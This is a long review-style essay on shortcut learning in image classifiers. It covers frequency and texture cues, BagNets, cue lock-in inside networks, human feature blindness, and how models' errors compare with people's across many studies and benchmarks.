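Any image can be broken down into low-frequency patterns, which carry gradual changes such as shading, and high-frequency patterns, which carry fine detail. Networks trained to predict continuous quantities usually learn low frequencies first, which could suggest that a "simple" pattern is just a smooth one.

Image classifiers do not always learn low frequencies first. In the 2023 conference paper *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues created four sets of artificial images. In each set, one class contained only one band of frequencies, while the others contained several. The networks learned that class first in all four sets, even when its band was the highest. In photographs from ten ImageNet classes, the networks were quick to learn zebras, which have unusually strong middle and high frequencies, and hummingbirds,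 which have unusually weak frequencies across almost the whole range.

Wang and colleagues found that a network could still recognise some classes, such as container ships and Siamese cats, when they kept only the 5% of image frequencies that mattered most for each class. When they filtered images of other classes in the same way, the network tended to label those as ships or cats too. Such frequency shortcuts can correspond to textures, shapes or colours.

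In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied images in which fine patterns matter more than outlines, such as tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces. Networks trained on these images based most of their decisions on a few of the lowest frequencies, which carry shading and camera effects. Removing these frequencies from both the training and the test images raised in-distribution accuracy by up to 10%. With artificial fog, which mainly disturbs low frequencies, the gain was up to 40%. On CIFAR-10, which contains everyday objects, in-distribution accuracy rose by only 0.6%.

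This looks like a natural counterpart to Shah and colleagues' artificial data, because the networks did better without the cue they preferred. But removing the lowest frequencies also evens out brightness across the images, which may explain part of the gain by making training easier, whatever the network had relied on before.

### Does it matter when a cue is reliable?

If early learning suppresses later learning, a network that first sees a cue when the cue is unreliable might never come to depend on it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested this idea by laying a faint texture over each CIFAR-10 photograph. In the first stage of training, the texture matched the object's class with a chosen probability. In the second stage, the texture strongly predicted the class for every network. The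 test images paired each object with the texture of another class.

| Texture matches class in first stage | Correct after first stage | Texture answers after first stage | Correct after one epoch of second stage | Texture answers after one epoch of second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 29.0% | 1.7% | 94.1% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 55.8% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
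| 75% | 8.8% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 99.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |

An unreliable texture clearly helped in the first stage, but one epoch (a pass through the training images) then undid most of the benefit. After 48 epochs, every network classified images by texture alone. Despite the paper's title, the results suggest that a cue's reliability in recent training matters more than its reliability at the start.

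In a second experiment, Park and colleagues kept networks fixed, most of them already trained on other images, and trained only a simple classifier on their features. Accuracy on the conflicting images fell slowly at first, from 56.9% when the texture matched by chance to 44.9% when it matched 75% of the time, then dropped to 11.4% when it always matched. Gradient starvation may explain the large final drop, since the images that push a classifier towards the object, those where the texture doesn't match, disappear only at 100%. The classifier also relied on the texture much less than networks trained from scratch did, probably because earlier training had already made the objects easier to extract, or more "available" in Hermann and colleagues' terms.

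Blurring or otherwise degrading the training images did not work as well as making texture an unreliable guide to the label. When the degraded texture still matched every label, accuracy on the conflicting images was only 5.6%.

### Is "simple" just another word for "preferred"?

The claim that networks prefer simple cues explains nothing if "simple" only means "preferred by networks". Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the field has no general and rigorous definition of a feature, and that earlier studies therefore used partly artificial images whose features were easy to name.

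Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by counting the pieces of a decision boundary, which avoids circular reasoning because it involves no network. But nobody can count the pieces needed to tell a car from a truck in a photograph, so their claim that a digit is simpler than a vehicle rests on intuition. Hermann and colleagues set availability themselves in their artificial data. For the bird pictures, they first inferred it from the network's excess reliance on the background, which is circular. They then changed measurable properties, such as the size of the bird, and found the expected effect.

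Scimeca and colleagues used networks to estimate each cue's complexity, so their measure is not independent of networks in general. But they measured each cue alone, then compared the resulting ranking with the order in which networks preferred the cues when choosing between them. The two rankings could have disagreed, so the comparison was a real test, though only of four cues in very plain pictures.

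Li and colleagues, whose 2026 paper on evolutionary game theory lists three existing definitions of a shortcut, propose one of their own. A core feature is one that two images share exactly when they have the same label. To decide whether a feature A is a shortcut relative to a feature B, they take pairs of images that differ in A but agree in B, and calculate

S_A = average of (1 if the model gives both the same answer, otherwise 0) − (1 if both have the same label, otherwise 0)

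S_B is calculated from pairs that differ in B but agree in A. A is a shortcut relative to B if S_A is smaller than S_B. The shortcut bias is (S_B − S_A)/2.

Suppose A is the colour of a handwritten digit and B, the core feature, is whether the digit is below five. A model that uses only colour gives different answers for two small digits in different colours, even though they have the same label, so S_A is −1. It gives the same answer for a small and a large digit in the same colour, even though their labels differ, so S_B is 1 and the bias is 1. For a model that uses only the digit, S_A, S_B and the bias are all 0.

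This definition is precise, but it depends on a trained model's answers, so it can establish that a model has taken a shortcut but not explain why. It is also very broad. Li and colleagues prove that if a core feature exists, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut. Their proof constructs one from the model's answers, so even scattered mistakes with no common cue would qualify.

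The rest of their theory treats training images as players in a game. Each image can strengthen either a part of the network that detects the core feature or a part that detects the shortcut, and its payoff is the resulting fall in its own loss. Under the paper's assumptions, the network comes to rely on the shortcut if every update uses all the training images, and on the core feature if each update uses a small random batch. In an experiment with coloured digits, in-distribution accuracy was 97.1% when each update used all the images and 98.1% with small batches. However, the theory assumes that the two parts of the network already exist. It also cannot explain most known shortcuts, because developers nearly always train image classifiers in small batches. In Shah and colleagues' theorem, which also concerns training in batches, the network relies on the simple cue.

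A more useful idea in the same paper is that networks first learn the features that account for most of the variation in the data, which anyone can calculate from the pixels without training a network. In the coloured digits, colour accounted for 25.4% of the variation and the digit category for 16.6%, and the network learned colour first. But the faint compression traces described in the previous section are hard to reconcile with this idea. They must account for very little of the variation, yet networks learned to use them when they matched the labels closely enough. The amount of variation a cue accounts for may help predict which of several equally predictive cues a network learns first, but a network can evidently favour a very predictive cue that accounts for hardly any.

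## Do models change strategy when a cue stops working?

A classifier's parameters usually stay fixed once training ends, so it keeps using the rule it has learned. That rule may still be flexible, as it is for the birdwatcher described earlier, who relies on the lake only when the bird is unclear. Starting with a network that cannot adjust in this way makes it easier to judge whether a trained network does.

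### A rule that adds up patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks called BagNets, which classify an image without using the arrangement of its parts. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with many of its 3 × 3 filters replaced by 1 × 1 filters, so no unit responds to more than a square patch of the image 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version.

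The network turns each patch p into a list of 2,048 numbers, h_p. For each class c, it multiplies these numbers by a list of learned weights, w_c, to get the patch's evidence for that class. The class's score is the average over all P patches:

score_c = (1/P) · Σ_p (w_c · h_p)

Suppose a picture of a bicycle has four patches. Each of the two wheels gives 8 points of evidence for "bicycle", the frame gives 2 and the sky gives 0, so the average score is 4.5. Shuffling the patches doesn't change the score. Replacing the frame with a third wheel raises it to 6, although the picture no longer shows a bicycle.

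On ImageNet, the version with 33-pixel patches had the right label among its top five answers for 87.6% of images, even though each patch covers only about 2% of the picture. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. Some of the evidence came from outside the object. The patches that contributed most to the label "tench" often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

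A BagNet is rigid in the sense that the evidence from each image patch depends only on that patch. A patch of grass adds the same amount to the "cow" score whether the rest of the picture shows a cow, a camel or nothing. If the grass disappears, the remaining patches determine the answer, but none gains weight to compensate.

### How closely did ordinary networks follow this rule?

Brendel and Bethge compared BagNets with four standard networks of the time. The class scores of the 33-pixel version correlated with those of VGG-16 at 0.88, which is only weak evidence that the two share a strategy.

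A more direct test was to hide several parts of an image, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, if the parts are far enough apart, hiding them all lowers the class score by the sum of the separate drops. If hiding a wheel lowers the "bicycle" score by 2 points and hiding the saddle lowers it by 1, hiding both lowers it by 3. In a flexible network that could use either part, the score would drop little when one was hidden and a lot when both were. VGG-16 behaved much like a BagNet for parts more than about 30 pixels apart. In deeper networks, the effects were less additive.

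The researchers also used BagNet heatmaps to choose which parts of an image to hide from the other networks. They covered the 100 most important squares of 8 × 8 pixels, about 13% of the picture. When the 17-pixel BagNet chose the squares, the average probability of the network's original answer fell to 0.15 for VGG-16, 0.26 for ResNet-50 and 0.37 for the deeper ResNet-152. Hiding these squares lowered the probability more than hiding those chosen by four heatmap methods that had access to the inside of the networks, so the standard networks evidently depended on many of the same small details as BagNet.

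VGG-16 still recognised images after a program had scrambled them into textures, with accuracy falling only from 90.1% to 79.4%. People found many of the scrambled images very hard to recognise. But the program preserves statistics of a network's internal features, which gives VGG-16 an advantage over people, and it does not work for ResNets or DenseNets. The evidence that ordinary networks merely add up local details is therefore strong for VGG-16 but weaker for the deeper networks that replaced it.

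### Animals put together wrongly

If a network adds up evidence from parts, putting the parts in the wrong places should hardly affect it. Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested this in 2022 with "Frankensteins", animal silhouettes that they took apart and reassembled incorrectly. EEDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don’t Match Human Visual Processing* reports that the pictures confused people but not the networks. According to the announcement by York University, where Elder works, the networks lack configural shape perception, the ability to recognise an object by how its parts fit together.

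The result agrees with Baker's earlier work on VGG-19, which also classified rearranged silhouettes well. It suggests that global shape contributed little to the networks' answers, since they performed almost as well without it. People, by contrast, depended on that single cue in this test and did badly without it. Whether the networks' insensitivity to global shape counts as a failure depends on the task. A bear with its parts in the wrong places is still recognisably made from a bear, so "bear" is a reasonable label.

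A network can pass the Frankenstein test by ignoring arrangement, so the test cannot show which networks can use arrangement. Anagram pictures are better for this because they put the same pieces in two arrangements that show different objects, so a network that ignores arrangement must get at least one wrong. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that 86 networks differed in their sensitivity to arrangement, and that the more sensitive ones also did better on other tests of shape. A network's shape bias did not fully explain its score, perhaps because shape bias also counts answers based on local shape.

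Training a network specifically to use spatial relations does not always work either. In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023) trained AlexNet to judge whether two outlines in a picture had the same shape. When they adjusted only the last layer, the network was right 54.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adjusting every layer improved performance on the shapes used in training, but performance on new shapes stayed near chance.

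In another task, the networks had to identify which of two polygons had more sides. They learned to do this for polygons with three to five sides, but performed at chance on polygons with six to ten. People learned all the relations in the study from relatively few examples and easily applied them to new figures. The networks had probably learned a shortcut, using some pattern other than the number of sides that gave the right answers in training.

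### Removing a cue inside the network

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, removed a cue from a network's internal activity but left it in the picture, unlike experiments that rearrange the picture itself. Their experiment therefore supports a narrower claim about rigidity than the paper's subtitle, which states that image classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed".

They started with an original image, such as a waterbird on water, and a second version with the same bird on land. They ran both through the same network and recorded the activity at each layer. Then they ran the original again, but at one layer they replaced the activity at the background's position with the activity recorded there from the other version. The remaining layers processed the altered activity. They repeated this procedure for each layer.

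To measure how much of the cue's influence this removed, they compared three scores for the class that the network had originally chosen:

W = (original score − score after overwriting) / (original score − score with the cue changed in the picture)

Suppose the network's score for "waterbird" is 6 with water behind the bird and 4 with land. If overwriting an early layer lowers the score from 6 to 4.2, W is 1.8/2, or 0.9, which means the overwrite removed nearly all of the background's influence. If overwriting a late layer lowers the score only to 5.8, W is 0.1. Wang and Lu say that a cue has "locked in" when W is 0.2 or lower for at least three consecutive tested layers.

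They tested ResNet-50 and a transformer, ViT-B/16, on the waterbird pictures and the city and country cars described earlier. For the cars, the cue was either the background or the extra object beside the car. In the table, depth runs from 0% at the first layer tested to 100% at the last.

| Pictures | Network | Cases with lock-in | Typical depth at which it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 61% |
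| Birds | ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 57% |
| Cars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 66% |
| Cars | ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 62% |

Lock-in happens because information spreads to other positions. In most cases, the difference between the two runs had begun to appear there before overwriting the original position stopped working. Overwriting a larger area delayed lock-in but did not prevent it. The timing of lock-in was fairly consistent with a different replacement background (rank correlation of 0.79 across 2,312 pairs of images).

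Some lock-in is almost inevitable, however, even in a network that uses the background sensibly. A standard ViT reads its answer from the class token, a separate summary unit that collects information from the whole image, and Wang and Lu never overwrote it. Once the class token has taken in the background, overwriting the background's own position can make little difference, and after the last layer it can make none.

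The experiment also does not show that networks overlook a cue's absence from the picture, because Wang and Lu kept only cases in which the network responded to a change in the pictured cue, with the original class's score falling by at least 0.5. Their other results indicate that the networks could identify most of the birds without the usual background. Removing the background cue from the bird pictures themselves lowered accuracy only from 98.1% to 93.0% on birds that had matched their surroundings, and it raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 85.7%.

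Lock-in matters more when researchers try to correct a network by changing its internal activity. Wang and Lu trained a module to repair the activity at the cue's position. The best repair before lock-in gave a worst-group accuracy 6 to 9 points higher than the best repair after it. A correction near the output may come too late because the cue has already influenced the rest of the computation.

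### When people were the rigid ones

People are not always flexible, even though they are the usual standard of flexibility. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, taught people and networks to sort unfamiliar figures into five categories. Each figure was made of coloured patches arranged in five bars. Both the arrangement of the bars (the figure's shape) and a second cue indicated the category. Depending on the experiment, the second cue was the colour and position of one patch, the colour of one bar, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure.

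Each experiment had 25 participants, who saw each figure for one second and learned from feedback over 300 training trials. The main network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and VGG-16 and AlexNet gave the same pattern of results. Test figures had both cues, only one cue, or two cues that indicated different categories.

When the two cues were equally reliable, people relied on shape in three of the four experiments. When only the other cue was available, they scored between 20% and 24%, compared with 20% for guessing. The network relied more on the other cue, although it also learned something about shape in those three experiments.

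The researchers then made shape less reliable by including it in only 80% of the training figures, while the other cue was present in all of them. Someone who went by shape and guessed the rest would be right about 84% of the time on average, compared with 100% for the other cue. The network switched almost completely to the better cue. People kept using shape in the same three experiments and again learned nothing measurable about the other cue.

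The colour of the whole figure was the exception. When it was as reliable as shape, 12 people relied mainly on shape and 13 on colour. When colour was more reliable, 7 relied mainly on shape and 18 on colour. So people could respond to how reliable a cue was, but different people took part in the two versions, and the researchers found no sign that anyone switched cues during an experiment.

Distraction by shape did not fully explain people's difficulty. In a further experiment with ten people per cue, the bars had no consistent arrangement, so only the other cue was useful.

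| Only useful cue | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Colour of the whole figure | 98.7% |
| Average patch size | 52.4% |
| Colour of one bar | 21.5% |
| Colour and position of one patch | 17.5% |

The network learned all four cues, but people scored at chance on the last two, even when the researchers told them what to look for, showed each figure for three seconds and offered more money. A pilot study had confirmed that people could see the patches. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that memory was the limit, since learning which bar matters means remembering several colours and comparing them from one figure to the next.

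By the definition used here, people were more rigid than the networks in this study, because they kept relying on a cue after a better one became available. The comparison is not quite even, because the participants had a lifetime of experience in which shape is a good guide to what things are. Malhotra and colleagues accept that some of them might have switched with much more practice. To give a network comparable experience, the researchers used a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted ImageNet images that raise shape bias. The network still came to rely on the other cue whenever it was more reliable than shape in the new training data, even when they froze 49 of the network's 50 layers.

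The networks' flexibility was also limited to the period when they were learning from labelled examples. Once trained on the figures with a more reliable second cue, the network scored close to chance in most of the experiments when that cue became uninformative and only shape was left. Neither the network nor most of the people kept track of both cues and fell back on shape, as an ideal learner would have.

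### Three meanings of "rigid"

Calling image classifiers rigid can mean that their weights are fixed, that a cue's influence on their output is the same in every image, or that they cannot detect when a cue has become useless. The evidence for these claims differs a great deal.

Developers normally keep a classifier's weights fixed when they use it, but a model with fixed weights can still adapt its strategy. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*, describe AdaptiveNN, a system that quickly scans a whole image and then chooses which regions to examine more closely. It uses what it has found so far to decide where to look next and when to stop. In a search task where the targets kept changing, it succeeded about 90% of the time without retraining, compared with about 20% for earlier methods. This result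 doesn't show that AdaptiveNN would ignore a misleading background, which is a different skill from choosing where to look.

When developers do change the weights, strategies can change quickly, as they did in Malhotra and colleagues' networks. Cutler and colleagues found something similar when they retrained all the layers of their networks on computer-generated objects that were shaded and seen from familiar angles. The networks could then also recognise flat objects seen from unusual angles, and did so better than people. One explanation they offer is that the networks had learned to ignore everything but the outline, because nothing else in the new training images helped much.

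The claim that each cue has the same influence in every image is true of BagNets, at least for separate patches, and roughly true of VGG-16. It is too strong for deeper networks, where the effect of one part of an image depends more on the others. But a network can adjust a cue's influence from image to image and still give it too much weight. The car classifier described earlier was usually wrong when both the background and the nearby object were misleading, even though the car was in plain view.

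The evidence best supports the third claim, that standard classifiers cannot detect when a cue has become useless. This is partly because a single image often lacks the necessary information. In the zoo that keeps both cows and camels on grass, no single photograph shows that grass no longer predicts the animal. A keeper would find out after a few visits, but a standard classifier processes each photograph separately and keeps no record of earlier ones, so it handles its thousandth camel on grass the same way as its first. Retraining could correct this, but only if someone has discovered that the cue no longer works and collected labelled images that show it.

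## Do more accurate models use better strategies?

A strategy can be better because it is closer to the one people use, or because it is more reliable when the images change. A model can become more humanlike but less reliable, or the reverse, although researchers often treat similarity to people as a sign of reliability because people handle unfamiliar images well. Most of the disagreement over whether more accurate models use better strategies comes from confusing these two meanings of "better".

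### More data narrowed the gap

The most hopeful evidence comes from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021). By then, networks had matched people on ordinary photographs for some years but did much worse on distorted ones. The paper compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. Some sets contained sketches, silhouettes or cue-conflict images, and others contained photographs with added noise, lower contrast, blur or rotation. People chose from 16 categories after seeing each image for a fifth of a second, and they might have done better with more time.

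The best models were at least as accurate as people on most of the test sets, and the amount of training data made the largest difference. Standard designs trained on 14 million to 940 million images were more accurate than a small vision transformer trained on about one million. Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million images, was much more accurate than people overall. This was real progress in reliability, but large web collections contain many greyscale and low-contrast pictures, so some of the tests probably differed less from these models' training data.

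The models' errors did not become more human-like to the same extent. Geirhos and colleagues measured error consistency, which is how much models and people agree, beyond chance, on which images are hard. On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs), people were still more accurate than the models, and more accurate models made more human-like errors. On the other 12 sets, where models had overtaken people, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. Noisy Student was very accurate but made errors unlike people's, while CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, came fairly close to people in both accuracy and error consistency.

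The researchers could not trace CLIP's success to a single cause. They used CLIP to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but it was no more robust than an ordinary one. A ResNet-50 trained by CLIP's method did poorly on the altered images.

Most models made similar errors, whatever their design. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the same shortcuts from the same data, and they found evidence for two predictions of this explanation. Two networks of the same design should agree less when trained on different images than two networks of different designs trained on the same images. A ResNet-50 should also agree more with a flexible transformer, which can learn the same shortcuts, than with a BagNet limited to patches 9 pixels wide. A more powerful design therefore offers little protection against a shortcut in the data.

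Five of the models show why a model's reliability and its similarity to people need to be measured separately. These models had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. Networks with stronger adversarial training had a higher shape bias, which made them more like people, but random distortions also harmed their performance more. Rotating the images by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%.

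### Where people and networks look

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compares which parts of an image people and networks use. Its maps of the parts people use come from two online games. In both, a player uncovers the parts of an image that seem most useful for recognising the object, and a partner tries to name the object from those parts. The partner is a network in ClickMe and another person in Clicktionary. ClickMe produced maps for 196,499 ImageNet images.

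The researchers used the gradient method to make heatmaps for each of 84 networks and correlated them with the players' maps. They divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the players, so that 100% would mean a network's maps matched people's maps as well as people's maps matched each other.

DenseNet-121, a convolutional network of moderate accuracy, agreed most with people, at 38%. Agreement fell among more accurate networks. ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy on ImageNet, 85.8%, but its agreement was only 22%, the same as a BagNet with 63% accuracy. People mostly chose parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, whereas the networks used more of the surroundings.

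These percentages are less informative than they look. The researchers also averaged all the players' maps into one, which was brightest near the centre, and compared it with the map for each picture. Only half of the networks agreed with people better than this single map did. Muzellec and colleagues found that the choice of heatmap method also matters a great deal, so part of the decline could come from how gradients behave in newer networks.

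Fel and colleagues also compared people and networks without using heatmaps of the networks. They showed 199 people pictures in which between 1% and 100% of the most important pixels were visible, and asked whether each contained an animal. They then compared how quickly people's and networks' accuracy rose as more pixels appeared. Again, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to resemble people less. The closest match was the BagNet, which cannot use the arrangement of an object's parts, so a network can evidently resemble people on this task without using a human strategy.

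Fel and colleagues consider two explanations for the trade-off. Recent networks may have become better than people at the task, or their gains may come partly from shortcuts in ImageNet. The researchers think the second is equally likely because some ImageNet labels are wrong, which makes a superhuman score hard to interpret.

### Training a network to look where people look

The same paper introduces a training method, the neural harmonizer, which adds a penalty for disagreeing with the players' maps. The full loss is

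L = λ₁ · Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖ + classification loss + λ₂ · Σ θ²

Here g is the network's gradient map for an image and φ is the players' map. Pᵢ smooths and shrinks a map to one of several levels of detail, so a network gets some credit for using roughly the right area. z rescales each map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which removes differences in overall strength. The plus sign replaces negative values with 0, so that only the most important areas count. The last term keeps the parameters small, and the two λs set the weight of each penalty.

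Suppose a picture has four regions. The players mark only the cow's head, and the network is sensitive only to the grass. After rescaling, the players' map is 1.73 at the head, the network's is 1.73 at the grass, and both are 0 elsewhere. The distance between the maps is √(1.73² + 1.73²), or about 2.45. Training can reduce this distance by making the network more sensitive to the head and less to the grass.

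Harmonizing a vision transformer raised its agreement with the players from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by about 4%. Agreement also rose clearly in three other networks, though one of them hardly became more accurate. These gains in agreement mainly confirm that the training worked, since the loss directly rewards agreement. The transformer also became more human-like on the animal task, which is a stronger result because that task was not part of the loss.

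A network can therefore become more accurate and more human-like at the same time, so the trade-off is avoidable and results from how developers usually train networks. But Fel and colleagues measured accuracy on ImageNet's own test images, so we can't conclude from their results that the harmonized networks are more reliable when the images change.

### Predicting a monkey's neurons

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) extended the comparison to the brain. Researchers had recorded neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a region that helps monkeys and people recognise objects, while monkeys looked at pictures. To score a network, researchers find the weighted sum of its units that best matches each neuron's responses to some of the pictures, then test how well the same sum predicts the neuron's responses to the others.

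On Brain-Score, a public ranking of such results, networks predicted neurons better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%. At that accuracy, the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. The best scores declined as accuracy rose further. Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal in hundreds of networks from a standard software library, of which 111 were about as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a much less accurate network from 2019. Agreement with the ClickMe maps also rose and then fell as accuracy increased.

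The researchers could not identify the cause of the decline. Accuracy and the amount of training data helped to explain how well the less accurate networks predicted neurons' responses, but they did not explain the differences among the more accurate networks, and neither did size or design. Linsley and colleagues think that the networks have found visual strategies that primates do not use, and they show heatmaps from a transformer in which watermarks and backgrounds are highlighted.

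That would mean the networks have become worse models of primate vision, but not necessarily worse at recognising objects. A network could use every valid cue in a picture, including ones too subtle for a monkey to notice, and still score poorly on this test. The researchers say that unfamiliar strategies might be valuable for tasks such as analysing biomedical images.

The choice of images can also create an apparent gap between people and models. In 2016, Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped or coarsened pictures step by step until most people failed to recognise them. At that step, the share of people who were right fell by 71 percentage points on average, while computer models' accuracy fell by only 14. Ullman's team concluded that people use features that the models lack. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a later test that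 used pictures at the limit of what a network could recognise. In that test, the network's accuracy fell fairly sharply and people's fell little. The original difference may therefore have arisen largely because the pictures were chosen at people's limit.

### Accurate models have less room to agree

Part of the apparent trade-off is arithmetic, because a difference in accuracy limits how high error consistency can be. The table shows this limit for a model compared with one person who is right on 72% of the images, about the human average in the 2021 benchmark.

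| Model's accuracy | Highest possible error consistency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 |
| 72% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.44 |
| 95% | 0.24 |

This limit helps explain the split that Geirhos and colleagues found. Where people were more accurate than models, a more accurate model came closer to human accuracy, which made greater agreement with people possible. Where models were already more accurate than people, further gains lowered the possible agreement.

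Wolff and colleagues calculated the highest error consistency a model could have with all the people tested across the whole benchmark. This limit peaks at 0.674, for a model with 67% accuracy, and approaches 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. But it does not fully explain why models are less consistent with people than people are with each other. Two people average 0.43, while a large CLIP model with 78% accuracy reaches only 0.28, well below the limit for its accuracy.

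The results of *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, August 2026) fit this mixed picture better than its title does. The study tested 45 models on visual grouping, the way people see separate parts or marks as belonging together. Only one of its four tasks, naming 80 black silhouettes, had separate measures of accuracy and of agreement with people's errors. The table gives some of the results.

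| Observer | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| MAE | 38.8% | 0.188 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |

Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than people, and four of these also agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. Across all 45, accuracy and error consistency had a rank correlation of 0.38, so more accurate models were slightly more human-like, the opposite of what the title suggests. Most of that correlation comes from the weak models. Among the 34 that beat people, the published figures give a correlation close to zero.

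Comparisons between individual models are very uncertain with only 80 images, since Klein and colleagues recommended 1,000 for this measure. The drop from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 could be largely chance. The other three tasks were picking the odd colour out of three, picking the odd object out of three, and counting the colours in a scatterplot. Models that did well on one task often did not on another, with rank correlations between tasks from 0.15 to 0.62, so being "human-like" is not a single property that models have to different degrees.

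### Fine detail and early vision

The human visual system loses fine detail, especially in a brief glance, whereas a network receives every pixel. In the experiments by Wolff and colleagues described earlier, blurring the test images affected shape bias and also made their large CLIP model's errors more like people's.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images |
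|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| CLIP model, normal images | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| CLIP model, blurred images | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

Blurring closed more than half of the gap in error consistency. It also lowered the model's accuracy to the human level, which by itself allows higher error consistency. But equal accuracy does not ensure high consistency, because Imagen, the image generator used as a classifier, had 71% accuracy and an error consistency of only 0.31.

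The researchers next used a program to search for the image filter that would make the model's errors most human-like. The filter it found mostly kept coarse patterns and removed fine ones. A filter based on measurements of how well people see coarse and fine patterns in a fifth of a second worked nearly as well, with an error consistency of 0.365. Some of the difference between people and networks therefore comes from what each can see rather than from their strategies. Blurring the images made the model's errors more like people's but lowered its accuracy by six percentage points, because the model had been using the fine detail.

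Another possible explanation is that networks resemble the first stage of human vision, and people's errors differ because of what the brain does afterwards, such as drawing on memory. If so, people who have almost no time for later processing should make errors more like those of networks. In *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) showed people noisy or blurred photographs for 8.3 to 267 milliseconds. A patterned image then replaced each photograph to interrupt processing, and people had 800 milliseconds to touch one of eight symbols.

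After only 17 milliseconds, people were right about 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and they already agreed more with each other than with any of the networks. Agreement between people and networks grew as people saw the images for longer. If the explanation were right, it would have peaked at short viewing times. The low agreement at 8.3 milliseconds means little because people were guessing, but the agreement at intermediate times is evidence against the explanation.

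The experiment could not entirely rule out later processing. The researchers estimated that up to about 200 milliseconds remained for it. Still, their result agrees well with the blurring experiment, since the loss of fine detail begins in the eye.

Klein and colleagues also compared ten networks that differed in design, size and training. They found no reliable link between any of these properties and human-like errors, apart from the effect of greater accuracy on distorted images. BagNet was the least human-like of the ten, although a network of the same kind had come closest to people on Fel and colleagues' animal task.

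Even the same measure can give different results on images from different sources. The error consistency between a ResNet-50 and a CLIP transformer was 0.67 on ordinary photographs from ImageNet's validation set, but 0 on those from its training set, which the ResNet-50 had already learned. This difference disappeared when the images were strongly distorted.

### Mild and severe distortion

The ranking of models also depends on how badly the images are distorted. Noise and blur settings have no common scale, so Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, ordered 65 conditions from the 2021 benchmark by how much they lowered people's accuracy. Each condition was a type of distortion at a particular strength. In 11 of them, people did no better than chance, so there was no human strategy to compare models with, and averages that include such conditions can mislead.

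The researchers combined error consistency with how often a person and a model give the same wrong answer, which is a stricter measure. They then divided the result by the agreement between people.

| Distortion, judged by human accuracy | Most human-like models | Least human-like models |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Vision-language models and convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
| Severe | Vision-language models and vision transformers | Convolutional networks |

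The vision-language models here were versions of CLIP and a related model, BLIP. Under moderate distortion, vision transformers were often at least as accurate as the other models, yet their errors were the least human-like. Under severe blur and noise, convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero. Guessing would produce the same result, so the drop may reflect a collapse in accuracy more than a different strategy. The model families also differ in their training data, and Xu and colleagues leave open how much of the pattern is due to design.

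Pooling all the distortions would hide both these reversals and the most consistent result, which is that people agreed with each other more than with any model.

### When accuracy did reveal strategy

Accuracy was related to strategy in a study of rats. Djurdjevic, Ansuini and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of Rats in Discriminating Visual Objects*, trained six rats to tell a three-lobed shape, the tripod, from 11 other objects. Some, such as a car, looked very different from the tripod, while others, such as a thick letter T, overlapped with it considerably. All six rats learned to reject the car, but only three reliably rejected the T.

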